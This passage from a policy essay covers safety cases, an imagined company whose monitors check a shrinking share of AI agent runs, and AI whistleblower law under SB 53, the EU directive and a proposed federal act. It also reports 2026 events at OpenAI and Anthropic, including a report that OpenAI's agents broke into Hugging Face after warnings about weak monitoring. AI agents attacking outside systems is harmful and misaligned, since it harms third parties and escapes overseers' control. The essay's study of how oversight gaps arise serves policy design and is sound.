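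In Gan's model, doing this early reduces a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, or a 25% chance to 14%. The best tested rule that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point. This challenges the case for the cap, since customers could bear most of the burden without any delay in capability. But the starting chances of catastrophe are assumptions, and the regulator in the model faces a deadline for every new capability, so it can't choose the long slowdown that Larsen and Dean want to make time for. A 51% chance of catastrophe is also a poor result for a policy close to the best available.

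### What a safety case can settle

At a single decision point, such as the start of a training run or a model's first internal use, a safety case can put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. It also makes the company commit in writing to what it believes and why, so an auditor can find the weakest step in the argument and a court can later see who accepted that step.

If the model changes every week, the same document serves more as an alert. Staff can use it to see which changes should prompt a new decision, but only if someone anticipated those changes. The engineer with the shared notes file would have had to ask permission if the original context had stated that every copy works alone. A cap or a lag could limit how much the system changed before anyone noticed the omission.

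Neither use gives researchers a way to prove that a dangerous model is safe if they don't yet know how, and neither tracks the total risk across assessments. As an example of a maximum, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies stay below a 1% existential risk a month. A company just under that limit for a year would run a risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If six companies did so independently, the total would be about 52%, even though auditors would have accepted all 72 monthly assessments.

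## Whistleblowers and employee protest

An auditor can question a safety case only about changes they know about. When copies of the imaginary coding model began sharing notes, the engineer who set up the file may have been the only person who knew that the safety case no longer described the system. Employees often see such changes first. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it. Reporting one bad decision is much easier than reporting a slow decline in standards.

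### A skipped test and thinning monitoring

Suppose a company has publicly promised to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. Three days before a planned launch, the testing software breaks, and a manager signs a form waiving the test because the model is "similar to the previous version". The tester who should have run it has the public promise, the signed form and an empty results folder as evidence. She knows when the launch is and who could postpone it, and a regulator could check her story in an afternoon by asking for the results.

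At another imaginary company, automated monitors check what AI agents do. In January the monitors can check 100,000 runs a month, which is all of them. The number of runs then grows by 40% a month, but nobody buys more computing power for the monitors.

| Month | Runs | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| January | 100,000 | 100% |
| February | 140,000 | 71% |
| March | 196,000 | 51% |
| April | 274,000 | 36% |
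| May | 384,000 | 26% |
| June | 538,000 | 19% |
| July | 753,000 | 13% |

An engineer who notices this in July can't say who decided to leave 87% of the runs unchecked, because nobody did. The monitoring team checks as many runs as it did in January, the researchers are running more experiments, as their managers want, and the finance department has kept to its budget. The company promised only "appropriate monitoring", so it hasn't clearly broken its word. If the engineer had complained in February, colleagues could have answered that they still checked most runs.

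The tester can simply ask the company to run the test before the launch, but the engineer first has to persuade people that there is a right amount of monitoring. Boisjoly had the same difficulty with the shuttle's O-rings for most of 1985, and he had no decision to oppose until the evening before the shuttle launch. The whistleblower in *AI 2027* is in a better position because there is a memo to leak.

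### The dispute over OpenAI's exit terms

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of his shares at nearly $2 million. Vox reported the terms that May, and within about a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their shares and released most of them from the promise. The problem was a specific clause that reporters could print and OpenAI could delete.

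In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to support open criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

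In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, opposing its plan to end control by its nonprofit parent. In May, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The company had also been talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the brief was one of several pressures on it. But the former employees had a specific proposal to oppose, and they could compare it with OpenAI's own charter.

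### What insiders disclosed in 2026

The real case most similar to the thinning of monitoring became public on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* report, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

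The reporters saw the messages but did not name the employees, and it isn't clear how specific the warnings were. If the account is right, the two employees warned senior people at OpenAI early about weak monitoring, and those people had the power to act but chose speed. The break-in would then meet the first of the four tests better than OpenAI's own account suggests, and Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable would be stronger.

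Jacob Coxon's warning was much vaguer, but it got a much bigger response. Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Rotblat, by contrast, had not told his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos.

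In his posts, Coxon wrote about the race as a whole and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reports that two days later, people familiar with Senate negotiations told Semafor that his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill. These anonymous sources may be simplifying, since the summer's break-ins had already alarmed Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could weaken protection for whistleblowers unless Congress replaced the state protections.

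David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, and complained that the company hurried from one launch to the next without enough care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted safeguards like those of the nuclear industry, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Although Robinson had seen many launches from the inside, he objected to the way the company worked rather than to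 a particular launch.

### The three dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two days after signing the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluators. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

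Wang, by contrast, said a technical error had given her access to an executive's email, and that she opened one message by accident and reported it within minutes, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Such details might help a thief, which could be a legitimate reason for secrecy. Outsiders don't have enough evidence to judge who is right.

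The dismissals may discourage other employees whichever account is right. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about them would make colleagues less willing to speak freely. Outside evaluators depend on such conversations, and an employee who isn't sure what is allowed may say nothing.

### A protest about speed

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research and that models might then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

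The statement is about the pace of the whole industry and accuses nobody of wrongdoing. The signatories attributed that pace to competition, which they said keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked for the ability to slow down later rather than for an immediate slowdown.

Unlike the scientists who signed the Franck Report in 1945, who had no control over the bomb, many of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* run the work they are worried about. They include Amodei, Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Their signatures are strong evidence that the concern is sincere and widespread, since they know the technology well and gain little by alarming their customers. But some of them could have slowed their own companies and chose instead to ask for a joint arrangement. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies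 to start designing such arrangements voluntarily, before the government became involved.

Some companies did act. Amodei took up the phrase in the title of his September essay, and in November Anthropic delayed a training run and adopted its 14-day waiting period. It is hard to know how much the statement contributed, because the July break-ins and the faster progress of the summer gave companies other reasons to act. The government has done less of what the signatories wanted. The White House accord covers each company's controls on its own models but has no mechanism for slowing all the companies together.

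A collective statement has more leverage than an individual report, because a limit on all frontier AI companies would keep more of its effect than a slowdown at one company. But if the statement names no company, number or date, everyone can easily support it and leave the action to somebody else.

### What the laws protect

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. The report must concern a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the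 report and quarterly updates to the company's directors. Late changes to the bill narrowed which employees qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act they learned about through work, including contractors and former employees. Breaches include acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without being plainly unlawful. Authorities normally have three months to respond, or six in justified cases. If they take no appropriate action, the directive can protect someone who goes public. An employee in San Francisco can use the channel, but European law would do little to stop an American employer from firing her.

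The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in May, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report concerns to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company. Reports could cover a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger". Employees who won a case would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

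In December 2026, PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* listed the bill as still in committee. In June 2026, two of its sponsors had offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If neither version passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a long series of whistleblower laws for particular industries, including one for nuclear energy in 1978.

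The tester and the engineer would fare quite differently under these rules.

| Law | Tester who reports the skipped test | Engineer who reports the thinning monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Strong protection if her job involves assessing these risks, because a large developer must follow its published safety plan | Protection only if the engineer's job qualifies and there is reason to fear a catastrophe, or if the company has broken its published plan |
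| EU directive | Protection if the AI Act required the test and she works in the EU | Possible protection, if the decline defeats the purpose of the Act's safety duties |
| Proposed federal act | Uncertain, because skipping the test may break only state law, so she might have to show a specific danger | Protection if the engineer reasonably believes the company is ignoring a "substantial and specific danger" |

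The federal bill may not protect the tester if the company skipped a test that only California law required, because the company might not have broken any federal law. If the company also told customers that it had done the test, it might have broken the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a separate House bill that would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that ban.

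The engineer would have the most trouble with the word "specific" in the federal bill, because falling coverage makes every kind of accident harder to notice but doesn't point to one in particular. The bill's standard has long applied to federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe under it. They also consider New York an exception among the states because its law protects more than reports of illegal acts. That protection comes from the state's general law, and Kwon and Casper found none in the RAISE Act.

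Even good protection can be too slow for a decline like this one. If the engineer reported it to European officials in April and got an answer three months later, the share of runs the monitors checked would have fallen from 36% to 13% in the meantime. Under the federal bill, a fired employee might have to wait 180 days for the Labor Department before going to court. The two OpenAI employees who sent the emails also needed someone to listen, and a law against retaliation does not make executives act on a warning.

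### Turning a decline into a decision

Companies could make slow changes easier to report by recording a baseline. In January, the company with the monitors could have written down that it checked every run, and could have required a named manager to approve any fall below 90%. That manager would then have had to sign off on the change in February, and the engineer would have known when it was approved, which document it departed from and whom to ask about it. As with small updates to a safety case, each change has to be compared with the fixed baseline rather than with the previous month.

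A log of exceptions would help in a similar way. Whenever someone skipped a check, the log would record who allowed it, why, and when the permission ended. Directors and outside evaluators would see the log. Mulloy's six waivers of the shuttle's launch constraint would have appeared in such a log, and its growing length would have been evidence of a problem.

A law could then protect anyone who reported a large, unapproved fall below a recorded baseline, even if the employee could not prove that it was illegal or would cause a particular disaster. But companies might record low baselines or go back to promising "appropriate monitoring". SB 53 holds large developers to what they publish, which already gives them some reason to promise less. Regulators would probably have to specify a few things that every company must measure.

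A serious objection to broader reporting is that it could expose trade secrets. Details of a company's security could help thieves, and details of its methods could help rivals. A 2016 federal law lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The tester could probably rely on this law, but the engineer, who suspects no violation, might not be able to. Congress could extend the law to cover confidential reports to officials about dangerous but lawful practices.

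Reports to private groups are harder to protect. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knows of no law that protects employees for telling outside safety organisations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. His caution makes sense if any organisation can receive the information, but it is less convincing for an evaluator the company has invited in. The federal bill covers reports to people "working for the employer" who can investigate, which may exclude METR because it is independent. The law could instead let employees speak to a list of approved evaluators, who would have the same duty of secrecy as officials.

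False alarms also do harm, because too many weak reports would lead officials to ignore the channel. Employees can misunderstand a project they see only part of, and some may use a safety complaint in a dispute about something else. But recorded baselines make reports quick to check. If an agency received 200 reports a year and spent three working days on a first look at each, it would need about three full-time staff. OpenAI could have checked its employees' warning with even less work by counting how many of its test runs had a monitor.
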